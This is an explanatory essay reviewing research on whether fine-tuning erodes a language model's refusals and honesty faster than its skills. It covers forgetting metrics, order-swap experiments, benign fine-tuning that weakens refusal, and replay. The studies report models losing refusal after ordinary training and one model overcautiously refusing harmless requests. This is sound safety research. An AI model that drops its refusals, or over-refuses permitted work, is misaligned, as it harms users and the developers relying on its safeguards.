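# Do capabilities outlast values when models are trained further?

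## What it means for a skill or a value to last

A large language model is trained in stages. Each stage adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, starting from where the previous stage left them. New training can therefore weaken what the model learned earlier, but AI safety researchers don't yet know whether it weakens everything equally. The model's tendencies to refuse harmful requests, be honest and keep a steady character may fade sooner than its knowledge and skills. If so, a developer can't assume that a well-behaved model will stay that way after someone else trains it for a new task.

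Suppose a company takes a finished chat model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on the company's own code, which contains nothing harmful. The model still writes code as well as before, perhaps better, but it now helps with some requests it used to refuse. Ordinary data can have this effect, though it doesn't always. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 1,600 everyday instructions with answers. The model had refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after this training it started listing the steps. When it was trained on the same amount of mathematics word problems instead, it still refused.

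Skills may be more deeply rooted than values, but this example doesn't establish that. The company's data gave the model practice at coding and none at refusing, and the two had very different training histories before the company received the model.

### Where skills and values come from

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and gains most of its knowledge and general command of language. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection of text. Frontier models now generally go through this stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), though developers have published little about how they build it. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the largest in a family of fully open models was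 trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, with the midtraining text weighted more towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of models using tools.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own responses, and training reinforces those that score well. People often describe RL as the stage that instils human values. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also credits it with sharpening mathematical reasoning and tool use. The K2 Team applied RL to its largest model in five areas, four of which were search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning.

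So the stages don't divide neatly into one for skills and one for values. Still, models mostly acquire knowledge early, from a great deal of data, and mostly learn to refuse requests late, from much less. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical safety dataset at more than 100,000 examples, which is tiny beside trillions of tokens. Developers also keep training deployed models to produce new versions, and each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

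This erosion is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning caused by training on new data. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so an update that helps with a new task can disturb the internal patterns that an old task depends on. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts human memory, where old material fades gradually as new material comes in, with neural networks, where new learning can effectively wipe out the old.

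Current models often lose less knowledge in further training than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Its benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning but not refusal.

### Telling a skill from a value

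A capability, or skill, is something a model can do when it tries, such as solving an equation or recalling a fact like a country's capital. A value is a learned tendency in how the model chooses to act, such as refusing harmful requests or being honest. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has inner experience.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction. They separate what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it will do by default, and add a third group for how reliably it carries out instructions. Their opening example is an 80-billion-parameter model that they trained further on legal data. Its scores on a broad knowledge test and an instruction-following test moved by less than one percent, while its answers became 4.3% less wordy and its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Ordinary benchmarks would miss the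 change in wordiness, which is a default behaviour. But the larger drop, in performance across languages, was in a capability, so the example doesn't show that only default behaviour drifts.

Some behaviours depend on both a capability and a value. To admit ignorance, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer (a capability) and a tendency to say so instead of bluffing (a value). If it bluffs more after fine-tuning, either part may have weakened. The way researchers group these behaviours doesn't settle which one. Thede and colleagues classify TruthfulQA, a benchmark that many people treat as a test of honesty, as a measure of what a model can do, while the K2 Team trained abstention, or holding back an answer, together with instruction following.

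Refusal has two parts as well. The model has to pick out the request as harmful, and then it has to decline.

### Gone, or only out of reach

Cao and colleagues checked which part of refusal had failed. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of eight chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. Refusal had clearly weakened in 84 of these versions.

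At the last token of the request, the frozen probe worked as well as it had before fine-tuning in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusal, the change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. The average scores of harmful and harmless requests moved closer together there, to a median of 53% of the original gap, and the scores became more scattered. Relative to that scatter, the probe kept a median of only 38% of its original separation. The information that a request was harmful had survived, but its connection to refusing had weakened. However, a probe only shows what information a model's internal activity carries, not whether the model uses it.

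Knowledge can be partly lost in the same way. Zheng and colleagues taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. Yet after brief retraining on half of the old questions, the model answered the other half almost perfectly, even though the retraining didn't contain those answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts can collapse and then partly recover while a model trains only on new facts. They argue that the new training first pushes all the old memories in one shared direction, which hides them without scrambling them, and then partly undoes the push. They attribute the lasting damage to slower changes to individual memories.

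So a low score may mean that the behaviour has gone or that the model no longer produces it by default. One way to find out is a relearning test, which measures how little new training brings the behaviour back. (This is also how researchers have shown that knowledge which a developer tried to remove from a model can return.)

The idea is much older than neural networks. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Memory*, memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn them again. The share of the original effort that he no longer had to spend came to be known as "savings":

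savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

An hour after learning a list, Ebbinghaus needed half of the original work to relearn it. Relearning took about a third less work than the original learning after a day, and a fifth less after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

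If memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings equals the fraction of the memory that survives the wait, however well the person knew the list at first. When a fraction f survives, relearning has to supply only the missing 1 − f, which takes 1 − f of the original time, so savings is f. Murre and Chessa (2022) prove this for any shape of forgetting curve in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*. The proof assumes that learning is linear, and there is little reason to expect that of a neural network, so savings in a language model is better as a sign that something remains than as an exact measure of how much.

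Psychologists brought the relearning method to neural networks, starting with Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* Quick relearning is evidence of a lasting trace only if a model that never had the behaviour would learn it more slowly. Zhou (2026) included that control in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. The model learned some invented facts properly. For others, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the link between them, and for a third set it learned a wrong answer. After further training on unrelated facts caused partial forgetting, the model relearned the properly taught facts faster than the unlinked ones in all three runs, while the wrongly taught facts had no such advantage. Compared with teaching the model entirely new facts, earlier teaching saved about 18% of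 the training updates, which suggests a real but modest trace.

The best-known relearning result for a value lacks this control. Zheng and colleagues used ten examples to turn a safety-trained chat model into an "absolutely obedient" one, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. A model without any safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so the recovery is only suggestive evidence that the value was still stored. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

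### Putting a number on retention

Retention is the share of a learned behaviour that remains after further training. Raw scores give a poor picture of it, because a model that never learned the behaviour doesn't usually score zero. The remedy is to subtract that level, the floor, from both scores:

retention = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

Guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If a model's score falls from 80% to 76%, it keeps 51 of the 55 points it had above guessing, or 93%. Refusal of harmful requests can be measured the same way. If a model without safety training refuses 10% of them, a trained model that falls from 95% to 60% keeps 50 of the 85 points it had above that baseline, or 59%.

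For multiple-choice tests, Harmon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Under that assumption, the model in the example knew 73.3% of the answers before and 68% after, and the ratio is again 93%. This figure measures only the net change. A four-point fall in accuracy could mean that the model lost four correct answers in a hundred, or that it lost fourteen and gained ten, so they also track each question separately.

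Refusal has no guessing rate to use as a floor, so researchers have to measure the floor on a model that never had the training. The refusal in the example keeps 63% if the floor is zero, but only 46% if the floor is 30%.

The gap between 93% and 59% does not by itself show that the value faded faster, because percentages compress differences near the top of the scale. A common way to avoid this is to convert a probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no upper limit. A behaviour that the model shows 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.9, and one that it shows 99.9% of the time has log-odds of 6.9. If further training lowers both by 2, the first behaviour drops to 72% and the second to 99.3%, a change that most tests would fail to detect. The first would therefore appear more fragile even though training shifted both by the same amount.

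This could easily happen in a comparison of knowledge with refusal. A model that scores 80% on a knowledge test rarely has an 80% chance on each question. More often it has learned some answers firmly and others not at all, and the firm ones can absorb a large push without changing the score. A much smaller push would lower the score of a model that refuses each harmful request with 95% probability. The bias can also favor refusal, if a developer has trained it far past the point where the model scores 100% on the test and the knowledge is shaky.

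Psychologists have argued over the same problem for decades. In *Measuring forgetting* (2014), Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert give an example from the memory researcher Alan Baddeley. One group falls from 80 correct answers out of 100 to 50, and another from 70 to 40. The second group lost a larger share of what it knew, but the first had the larger increase in errors, 150% compared with 100%. Elliott and colleagues advise matching the groups at the start, at a level low enough that neither is near the maximum score.

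### What a fair comparison has to match

For a skill and a value in a language model, matching means at least four things.

1. When the model learned each. Refusal usually arrives late, so an experiment that compares it with pretraining knowledge may only be comparing late learning with early learning.
2. How much training each had. A fact that recurs across a trillion tokens has had far more practice than a rule from a short safety run.
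3. How strongly the model held each before the new training began. Equal scores aren't enough, since 99% and 99.9% look alike on a small test. Extra study after a perfect score also slows forgetting in people, at least for a while. Whether better-learned material fades at a different rate in general remains in dispute, as Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, explain in reviewing earlier work.
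4. Whether the later training practises the behaviour or opposes it. The company's code keeps coding in use. If every example in the data also shows an assistant doing what the user asked, it may push against refusal without containing a harmful word.

Few studies meet all four conditions. Strength is probably the hardest to match, because doing so requires measurements on individual questions and requests, not just an average score. Timing is the easiest, since an experimenter can teach the same skill and the same safety behaviour in both orders.

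## Experiments that swap the order of skill and safety training

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct version of this swap. They started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained but not safety trained. They paired each of three capability tasks, covering science and common sense, with each of three safety tasks, making nine pairs. For each pair, they fine-tuned the base model on the two tasks in both orders. Every task got 2,261 examples and 100 training steps, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

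Ung and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in the first task's score while the model trained on the second. In all nine pairs, the drop was larger when the safety task came first than when the capability task did. The average drop was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for capability. They suggest that the difference comes from the curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises.

The safety losses were also larger for some demographic groups than for others, which Ung and colleagues call "biased forgetting". A model could keep most of what it had learned about toxic statements on one group and lose most of it for another, while its average score fell only moderately. The rate of forgetting may therefore vary even within one safety task.

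The models recovered when the researchers mixed about 5% of the safety data into the later training, a method called replay. Replay requires little extra training, but this result doesn't show whether the extra examples preserved the old learning or taught it again.

### What the nine pairs can't separate

The result is consistent, but the number of points lost doesn't measure how much of the gain was retained. Llama 2 had probably learned much of the science and common sense in pretraining, so fine-tuning had less to add, which left less for later training to remove. Suppose the base model scores 60% on a science task, fine-tuning raises the score to 65%, and safety training then lowers it by 3.8 points. The model has kept only 24% of what fine-tuning added. Now suppose its score on a safety task rises from 50% to 90% and then falls by 17.9 points. It has kept 55% of that gain. With these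 invented starting scores, the safety task loses nearly five times as many points but retains a larger share of its gain.

One of the real pairs has a similar problem. CommonsenseQA 2, a capability task, and ToxiGenQA, a safety task, both offer two possible answers, so guessing earns 50%. The score on each fell to nearly 50% after training on the other. The safety task lost more points only because it had started higher. Almost no above-chance performance remained on either task, so they tie by the measure of retention used here.

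It's also doubtful that all three safety tasks measure values. ToxiGenQA tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about minority groups. BBQ tests whether a model's answers to questions about people from different social groups follow stereotypes, which is partly a test of reasoning. Both are closer to recognising a harmful request than to declining it. Only SaFeRDialogues, a set of conversations in which one speaker objects to something unsafe and the other has to respond well, mainly tests how a model chooses to act.

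The nine pairs contain only six tasks, so they are not nine independent results. Suppose some tasks are more fragile than others for reasons unrelated to safety. There are 20 ways to pick three tasks out of six, so the three safety tasks would be the three most fragile one time in 20 by chance. If the nine pairs were independent, the safety task would be the more fragile one in every pair only one time in 512.

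The effect was also uneven, ranging from 0.84 points in one pair to 46.85 in another, and the largest value alone adds more than five points to the average. Other order experiments suggest that the smallest effects could be noise. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) trained models on identical examples in two orders and, with three seeds per order, could reliably detect only differences above about two points. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared orders for six pairs of mathematics skills and found a largest effect of 6.2 points. When they repeated that comparison twice, they got 1.0 points and then 1.5 points in the opposite direction. An average gap of 14 points is harder to dismiss as noise, though it comes from a different model and different tasks.

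A deeper difficulty is that swapping the order changes two things at once: which task the model forgets, and which task makes it forget. As a rough model, say that the loss on a task is its own fragility plus the disruptiveness of whatever comes next. Then:

safety loss − skill loss = (safety fragility − skill fragility) + (skill disruptiveness − safety disruptiveness)

The experiment measures only the combined effect of how fragile the earlier training is and how much damage the later training does. Safety training might be no more fragile than skill training, and the capability data might just do more damage to whatever came before. Training on one skill can also damage another. Chen and colleagues found that training on two mathematics skills in separate blocks gave worse results than mixing them, and that 76% of the difference came from forgetting the skill trained first. To separate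 the two effects, a researcher would have to test how well a skill and a safety behaviour each survive training on the same third task.

Ung and colleagues meet the first of the four conditions for a fair comparison, timing, as far as fine-tuning goes. They nearly meet the second, the amount of training, since the steps were equal, but pretraining gave the capability tasks a head start. (Their dataset table also lists 6,306 examples for SaFeRDialogues instead of 2,261.) They didn't match how strongly the model held each behaviour, or whether the later data gave practice in it or trained against it.

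### Swaps with the opposite result

A later swap experiment found that safety training lasted and helpfulness training didn't. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, which scores safety and helpfulness on separate scales from 0 to 3.

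Most of these tasks are legitimate requests that an agent can carry out carelessly. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. Before Plaut's training, one of the models guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

Both kinds of training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it to favour the better one. Plaut ran safety first and helpfulness second, then the reverse, and also ran each alone. The measure of what lasted was:

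safety persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The measure resembles retention, but its floor is a model that received only the second kind of training. The formula for helpfulness is the same, with safety and helpfulness swapped. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, ranging from 64% to 105% across models and settings. The average share of the helpfulness gain that remained after safety training was 11% at one training setting and 4% at the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

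This is good evidence that later training doesn't always undo safety training. It's weaker evidence about values and skills, because helpfulness on ToolEmu isn't purely a skill. An agent that stops to ask a question scores lower for helpfulness even if it could have finished the task. The experiment therefore largely compared a habit of checking first with a habit of acting at once, and both are values in the sense used here.

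The two habits also started at different levels. One of the two evaluator models scored the untrained models between 2.17 and 2.69 for helpfulness but only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety, so safety training had much more room to change them. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment meets the timing condition and used the same training method for both habits, but it didn't match strength. It meets the fourth condition better than Ung and colleagues' work does, because the two kinds of training tended to work against each other. Across all the trained models, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness.

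*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) made a similar swap using its own training method. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores averaged 86.25% when harmlessness was trained first and 82.09% when helpfulness was trained first, but the averages don't show which of the two scores dropped.

Safety training can also badly damage a skill the model learned earlier. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The main example started as a 32-billion-parameter chat model that gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions. Training it to reason raised its average score on three hard mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also raised its rate of harmful answers to 60.4%. Further training on 1,000 safety examples cut that rate to 0.8%,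 but lowered the reasoning score to 32.5%, below the chat model's original 40.8%.

The form of the safety examples seems to have mattered a great deal in this apparently complete loss of skill. Each example paired a harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. When Huang and colleagues instead used 1,000 examples with long reasoning, the model kept 69% of its reasoning gain, though it still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions. The short examples may have taught the model to cut its reasoning short, in which case part of the loss was a change in its default behavior rather than its ability. Huang and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, which would help settle this.

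The size of the update matters too. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) made reasoning models safer without harming their reasoning by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Loss of reasoning ability is still a problem, though, and *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a three-stage training method to avoid it.

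These results make it hard to generalize the order effect that Ung and colleagues found. Later training can erase a skill or leave a value intact, depending on what the training contains and how much it changes the model.

### Six orders of the same three skills

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took finished chat models and taught them three skills in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders of the skills, but safety training always came first, so the experiment didn't swap skill and safety training. It did put refusal and the earlier skills through the same later training, which Ung and colleagues didn't do.

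The two main models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each skill had 5,000 examples, none of them aimed at safety, and the researchers trained the models with LoRA. After each skill they sent the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. These are the shares of harmful answers at the end:

| Order of training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any new skill | 52.1% | 5.8% |
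| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

Every order made both models less safe. The average share of harmful answers rose to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The skills barely faded. On average, the two that a model learned first fell by at most 2.3 points from their best scores. In a smaller check on a third model, Gemma 2 9B, harmful answers also rose in every order, but by less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

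However, refusal was exposed to three rounds of further training, and a new skill to two at most. A more even comparison starts after the first round, when the model has already learned the first skill. From there to the end, harmful answers rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points on Mistral and 10.4 on Llama, though on Mistral they fell in three of the six orders. Refusal still seems to hold up worse than the skills, but the gap is much smaller than in the totals. The comparison is still rough, because points on a summarising test and percentage points of harmful answers are different units.

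The developers had also trained the models to refuse some time before the new skills were added, using their own data and methods. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment therefore doesn't meet the conditions on timing, amount of training or strength. It partly meets the fourth, since everything was exposed to the same later data, but code completion and question-answering may not be neutral towards refusal. Llama had been overcautious, refusing 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. After training on the three skills, it refused only 12.3%. Much of what it lost looks like a general readiness to refuse, including refusals that its developers wouldn't have wanted.

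The last skill learned had a large influence on how often the models gave harmful answers. Llama gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests when it had just learned science questions as its first skill, but to an average of 47.7% when science came last. In one order, however, Mistral's share of harmful answers fell from 72.9% to 57.9% while it was learning code, even though the data contained no safety examples. Perhaps a hidden tendency to refuse came back, like the old facts that Palit and colleagues saw return during unrelated training.

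Another possibility is that a model that has just been trained on code might give useless answers that the automated judge marks as safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to harmful requests, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not have people check their judge's labels.

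Order mattered much less in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and code in all six orders. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9, depending on the order. In the order studied most closely, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 46.1% to 44.8%, so it kept 94% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The combined score fell far more than the MMLU score, but most of the knowledge that MMLU tests came from pretraining, so this comparison has the same problem of unequal training histories.

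Changing the order of training can have opposite effects under different training methods. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), moving a reading task earlier in a series of four tasks raised the success rate of harmful requests from 7.8% to 15.5% under one method and lowered it from 15.5% to 12.8% under another.

### Replay can preserve refusal or teach it again

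To address the question left open by replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each skill. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests that looked risky with helpful answers. They trained on the safety examples either by ordinary imitation of the supplied responses or by distillation, which trains the model to match the original chat model's output probabilities on those examples. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

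| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Imitation | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitation made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, so it did more than preserve old learning. It taught the model to refuse more often, and Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked risky. Distillation came much closer to retention in the strict sense. It kept both models close to where they began, and Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests. With either method, the models' scores on code, summaries and science stayed close to those without replay.

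## Fine-tuning a finished model on ordinary data

Developers usually fine-tune a released chat model to teach it a task, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can also change what the model refuses. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, for one pass over public datasets that contain nothing harmful. They gave the models the same harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning the model fully did what the request asked.

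| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more percentage points, but points are misleading near the ends of the scale. In log-odds, Alpaca lowered Llama's tendency to avoid such answers by 4.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 2.1, so the model that stayed safer had moved about twice as far. (The first figure is shaky, because with a starting rate of 0.3% a single extra bad answer would change it noticeably.)

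Qi and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned models still performed reasonably well on harmless tasks, but their main experiments measured only harmfulness. Those experiments show that refusal weakens, but not whether it weakens faster than a skill would.

Even the harmfulness rates depend partly on skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose to 31.8% after one pass through the Alpaca data, but was 27.3% after three passes and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that the extra passes overfitted the model, making it worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A falling harmfulness rate can therefore mean that the model lost skill without recovering the value.

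The damage was also uneven. For example, the models complied with requests about fraud and political campaigning more often than with other kinds of harmful request in every benign case they examined. They suggest that one reason is that the developers' safety data covered some kinds of harm less thoroughly than others. If that's right, refusal weakened most where the models had the least training in it, as one would expect of a skill too.

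### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They used the same two sets of everyday instructions, with no safety-related questions, and trained every combination of model and dataset with five random seeds. In every case, the fine-tuned model carried out more of the 440 unsafe instructions in the test than it had before.

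The size of the increase in compliance depended partly on the random seed. After four passes over Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the unsafe instructions under one seed and 82% under another. So a gap of a few points between two studies that each trained one model may well be noise.

In their most informative experiment, they kept the questions from both datasets but trained Llama on its own answers to them. Its compliance with harmful requests ended up only slightly above where it started, far below the level that the datasets' original answers produced. With Dolly's questions, compliance fell at first. So something in the datasets' answers weakens refusal, not the process of fine-tuning by itself.

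That something is unlikely to be new knowledge, since the datasets cover general topics the model already knew about. Fraser and colleagues point to the content or format of the answers. Their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. A model already gives high probability to text it wrote, so training on that text changes the weights very little, which may be why refusal survived. Measuring the same models' skills would have helped here, but the study covered only safety.

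Higher compliance also doesn't always mean more harmful answers. When Mistral complied with requests for hate speech after fine-tuning, its answers were more toxic on average than before. Llama complied more often, but the average toxicity of its answers barely changed, and one answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

*CapTrack*, a framework by Thede and colleagues, is a broader test because it measures many skills and default behaviours in the same fine-tuned models. They further trained seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. Some models imitated 60,000 example answers (SFT). Others trained on 126,000 pairs of better and worse answers with DPO, the method Plaut used in the experiments on agents. A third group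 had SFT and then DPO.

Their 28 benchmarks fall into three groups. The first, "can", covers knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rephrasing, new subjects and other languages. The second, "will", covers which requests a model answers, how much relevant information it includes, and how long and heavily formatted its answers are. The third, "how", covers skills such as following instructions, using tools and staying consistent over several turns. They express each result as a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall from 80 to 76 counts as −5%.

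These are some of the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | can | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Following instructions | how | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Relevant information included | will | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | will | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
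| Use of formatting | will | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes in default behaviour are in length and formatting, which are hard to count as the loss of a value. A model that starts to write shorter answers may simply have picked up the style of its new examples, and Thede and colleagues warn that such drift can be harmless or even useful. Default behaviour seems to drift much more than skill, but performance across languages fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models, almost as far as the style measures did.

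Refusal of unsafe requests, the most important measure here, fell by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models after DPO on the legal data. Under the same training, Llama's reasoning fell by 1.2%, its knowledge mostly held, and performance across languages fell by around 9% in the affected families. So refusal held up worse than reasoning and about as well as performance across languages. This only weakly supports the idea that values are more fragile than capabilities, because the result depends on which capability is compared with refusal.

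A small percentage drop in refusals can also mean a large rise in harmful answers. If a model used to refuse 95 harmful requests in 100, a fall of 7.1% would leave it refusing about 88, and its harmful answers would more than double, from 5 to 12. The percentage changes for skills understate the loss of knowledge on multiple-choice tests because they are calculated without subtracting the score a model would get by guessing.

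The size of the changes depended more clearly on the training method than on whether a measure tested skills or values. In a comparison with matched data and settings, the average change across all measures was −12.7% after SFT and −2.7% after DPO. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point throughout training, which probably limits how far it can drift. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses. Llama's ability to follow instructions went from 13.5% below its original level to 1.7% below, and some of the lost mathematical ability returned. Because these skills returned so easily, SFT had probably hidden them rather than erased them.

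When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal examples with the same amount of general training data, the average results were mixed and refusal of unsafe requests got worse, so specialised data doesn't explain the decline either. This fits the earlier findings with Alpaca and Dolly, which are also general datasets.

### Knowledge that an unchanged average hides

Models lose skills too, and average scores can hide the loss, so Harmon and colleagues track each question separately. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer", meaning that new training improved performance on old questions.

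Guessing produces both kinds of change even if the model's knowledge stays the same, so they subtract the number expected from chance. On a test with k options, a model that guesses evenly when it doesn't know gets one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. The expected share of lucky answers that later turn wrong is

forgetting by chance = (share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after

A model might score 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, while 12 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. Chance accounts for (0.3 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 of the 12 answers that became wrong, so the model forgot the other 9. Of the 70 answers it first got right, 10 were lucky guesses, so it forgot 9 of the remaining 60, or 15%, even though its average score did not change.

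They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Most post-training caused low or moderate forgetting. Turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model caused more forgetting in general knowledge and culture, and some reasoning models had high forgetting in culture. The same training greatly improved performance in mathematics. Larger models usually forgot less, but Thede and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own seven models.

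In models already trained for chat, forgetting seemed to depend on the amount and breadth of the new data. Small sets of worked reasoning examples caused little forgetting. Training on a large amount of code reasoning caused a lot, but some of the apparent forgetting came from models replying with a number when the test asked for a letter, or putting the answer inside Python code. As with the hidden facts in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a wrong answer here doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

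This method could also be applied beyond knowledge, for example to refusals. A model's refusal rate could be 90% both before and after training even if the model had begun to refuse one kind of request and stopped refusing another. The uneven losses across kinds of harm suggest that this can happen.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

So far, all the training that clearly damaged refusal was supervised. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to train reasoning models. In this method, a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem and rewards it only if it's correct. They compared each of six models trained this way, and two trained by SFT, with the model it started from. The test was 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections.

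On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. On a separate harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score fell by 0.02 after RL and rose by 0.83 after SFT. Accuracy on mathematics stayed the same or improved with RL. Cho and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind avoids the usual trade-off between safety and capability.

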